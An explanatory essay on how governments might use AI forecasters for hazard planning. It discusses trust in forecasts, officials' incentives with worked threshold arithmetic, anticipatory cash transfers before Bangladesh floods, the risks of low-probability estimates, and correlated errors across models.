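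Users of an AI forecaster will find out within months whether it was right about elections and petrol prices, but they may never find out whether it was right about the virus. If the tool is good at questions like the first two and bad at questions like the last, officials will learn to trust it and have no way to learn when they shouldn't. In a further experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

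Other evidence suggests that people discount AI forecasts. In *How can AI probabilities be informative?*, Nakamura and Kimura (2026) asked 222 students to evaluate statements about the chance that a share price would rise. Their model of the answers implies that the students gave less weight to a probability from an AI than to one from an expert. Research summarised in Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* found that managers reacted more strongly to errors by an AI than to the same errors by an ordinary statistical model. A well-publicised false alarm might therefore damage the credibility of an AI forecaster more than that of an ordinary statistical model.

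People may also reject a forecast because they dislike it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a goal on which its author's own movement was spending heavily. They gave 1% and 2.2%. The post concluded that such an unusual question was probably outside what these systems are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look". The excuse may well be correct, but people could use it to dismiss any unwelcome forecast of something unprecedented, including a minister who doesn't want to pay for laboratories.

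### Why a minister might ignore a 30% warning

Officials can believe a forecast completely and still have reasons to do nothing. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a severe flood next week. Evacuating a valley costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if the flood comes. In millions of dollars, evacuation is worthwhile when

10p > 2,

where p is the probability of a flood. The threshold is 20%, so the minister should evacuate. Seven times out of ten, though, no flood will come and the minister will have emptied a valley for nothing.

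If the blame for a false alarm weighs as much with the minister as another $3 million of costs, the condition becomes

10p > 2 + 3(1 − p),

and the threshold rises to 38%. Voters also rarely thank anyone for a disaster that didn't happen. If the minister gets credit for only half of the harm prevented, the left side falls to 5p and the threshold rises to 63%. The 30% forecast is perfectly accurate and the minister ignores it. A better forecaster that moved the figure from 25% to 30% would not change the decision either.

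These amounts are invented, and fear of blame can also make officials do too much. An Italian court convicted scientists after the L'Aquila earthquake for failing to warn, and officials who remember a case like that may evacuate too readily. But if officials do nothing about a 1-in-200-year virus, most of the blame will probably fall on somebody who takes office decades later, whereas they would have to pay for laboratories this year.

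### Cash five days before the flood

One way round this is to decide in advance what forecast will trigger a payment, while nobody is yet under pressure. The World Food Programme tried this in Bangladesh in 2020, with money from the United Nations' emergency fund. The Center for Global Development describes a trigger in two stages, both based on forecasts of how much water would come down the Jamuna River:

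- Ten days ahead, a forecast of a flood expected about once in five years started the preparations.
- A second forecast released the money, which reached people's mobile phones five days before the flood peaked.

More than 23,000 very poor households were due to receive 4,500 taka each, about $53, enough for two weeks' food. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* reports that help arrived 100 days earlier than it had after the previous year's floods. The money was already available, so nobody had to photograph the damage and appeal for donations first.

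*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating than similar households that received no transfer. They were also 12% more likely to evacuate and 17% more likely to move their livestock to safety. The Center for Global Development concludes that speed is crucial, which is plausible because households can't use money that arrives after a flood to move livestock before it. But the evaluation compared cash with no cash, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the timing. The scheme ran again in the 2024 floods, with a new evaluation.

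A trigger for the ministry's virus would be harder to design than one for a flood that comes every five years, because planners see several such floods in a career and can check the forecasts and adjust the threshold. For the virus, they could use a precursor as the trigger, such as a new respiratory virus starting to spread between people. If one such virus in twenty goes on to kill 2 million, as assumed earlier, the expected toll when the trigger is met is 100,000 deaths. If the ministry released $500 million each time and prevented only 1% of the deaths, it would save an average of 1,000 lives per release.

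Nineteen out of twenty releases of money would not be followed by a catastrophe. The ministry should say so when it sets up the fund, so that the first such release doesn't look like a scandal. It should also tie the trigger to something observable, such as laboratory confirmation of spread between people, since an AI forecaster's probability might cross a threshold simply because newspapers had started writing about the virus.

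Pre-committed money cannot replace regular spending on preparedness. A household can use $53 within five days, but nobody can build a laboratory or train its staff that quickly. Laboratories and training have to be paid for from the ordinary budget, in years without an emergency.

### A reassuring 0.1%

A tool can do worse than fail to change priorities. Imagine a hazard that would kill 2 million people and has a true chance of 1% a year. Preparations would prevent half of the deaths, and the ministry is willing to pay up to $1 million for each death prevented. The most it should spend each year is

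0.01 × 2,000,000 × 0.5 × $1 million = $10 billion.

If the AI forecaster estimates 0.1%, the same calculation justifies a budget of $1 billion, a tenth of the earlier figure. A programme that costs $3 billion a year, which was a bargain under the earlier estimate, would now cost more than it is worth.

Before it had the tool, the ministry might have had only the words "unlikely but possible" and funded the programme out of general caution. A figure with a decimal point looks like better grounds for a decision. Probabilities near zero are the hardest to check, yet the students in Nakamura and Kimura's study rated probabilities near either end of the scale as more informative than moderate ones, whether an AI or an expert supplied them.

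The reassurance is sometimes justified. If the true chance is 0.1%, cancelling the programme frees $3 billion a year for something more useful. A ministry with no estimate may well spend nothing, as insurers did before Hurricane Andrew, so the lack of a number does little to prevent neglect.

Publishing a range would make the error less harmful. If officials think there is a 23% chance that 1% is the right figure and a 77% chance that it is 0.1%, the average is about 0.31%, which barely justifies the $3 billion programme. That average depends heavily on the higher figure, which a single best guess would have hidden. The ministry should also publish the break-even probability, here 0.3%. Experts who can't defend an exact estimate may still be able to argue usefully about whether the chance is above or below that.

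Ranges can mislead as well. In the tests on measles outbreaks, language models often set their upper estimates too low, so the ministry shouldn't assume that a tool's range is wide enough. A very wide range, such as 0.01% to 5%, lets the treasury quote one end and the laboratories the other. Officials would still have to say how likely they think each part of the range is.

### Twenty ministries with the same forecaster

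Suppose a pandemic reaches twenty countries, and each has a 25% chance of misjudging the virus so badly that it fails to prepare. If each country's ministry makes its own forecast and their errors are independent, five countries will be unprepared on average, and the others can send them tests and doctors. The chance that all twenty fail is less than one in a trillion. If all twenty rely on the same AI model, the average number of failures is still five, but there is a 25% chance that all of them are unprepared at once.

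Insurers already worry about relying on too few risk models. Heinrich and Farmer note that only three important companies supply catastrophe models, and many insurers use just one model. INET Oxford's *Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models* describes simulations they ran with a colleague, in which a greater variety of models helped prevent one insurer's failure from spreading to others. An Amlin manager quoted by Leader's Edge (2015) compares the danger to the American mortgage crisis, when models of loan defaults proved wrong and "the whole market went at the same time".

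Buying models from several companies may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the standard formula, three equally accurate forecasters with errors that similar are worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3.) The correlation exaggerates how many mistakes the models share, because it measures errors against what happened. Two forecasters who both correctly give a coin toss 50% have identical errors, and neither has made a mistake. The models were also old ones without a news search. All three gave probabilities that were too high on average, so the error they shared in this test was alarm, not neglect.

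Spiro found no sign that human forecasters on Metaculus moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared, beyond what the evidence justified. The test would probably have missed a small effect. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than these models were, so they had less reason to copy the models than a busy official would.

The usual reply is to keep a human estimate that owes nothing to the machine. It can be useful even when the humans are worse. Let the AI forecaster's average squared error be 1. Averaging its forecast with that of an equally good model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with its own, gives a squared error of

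(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.95.

Averaging the AI's forecast instead with that of a committee whose squared error is 2, but whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, gives a squared error of (1 + 2) / 4 = 0.75, so the less accurate adviser helps more. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets but still added information to them.

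If the committee's squared error were 4, however, the average would be worse than the AI's estimate alone. Something similar may explain why averaging the best human's judgments with the best model's did not beat the model in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a contest in predicting which business ventures would succeed. Different countries could also divide the work, with one relying on epidemic simulations and another on historical records. Several models built in the same way don't amount to several approaches, as PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) says of insurers.

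### Harford's reservations

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist and writer Tim Harford (2026) accepts that AI forecasts have become impressive but doubts that people should hand forecasting over to AI. He is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems, since a prediction can also be an attempt to shape what happens. A ministry that asked about the risk of an AI-caused disaster would probably be using a model from a company with a stake in the answer.

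Harford's other objection is that forecasting is often valuable for the process as well as the number. A good planning exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think through a future they would otherwise avoid considering. Someone who gets the probability from a machine misses this, much as a student who has a machine write an essay misses the thinking. Harford also cites work by Tetlock and colleagues which found that forecasting tournaments tend to make participants less politically polarised.

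This is a strong argument for holding such exercises, but a weaker one against using AI forecasts, because no ministry can run a proper exercise on sixty hazards every year. Astral Codex Ten got a researched forecast from an AI system in five minutes for $8, and estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. For most of the sixty hazards, the realistic alternative to an AI forecast is a figure that nobody has looked at since the last register.

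The ministry could therefore run the AI on the whole list and reserve staff time for the few hazards where a mistake would do the most harm, or where the AI's estimate differs from the existing one. Officials would write down their own figures before seeing the AI's. They would need to do this regularly, because a committee that hasn't made its own forecast in ten years can't offer an independent one when the AI returns 0.1%.
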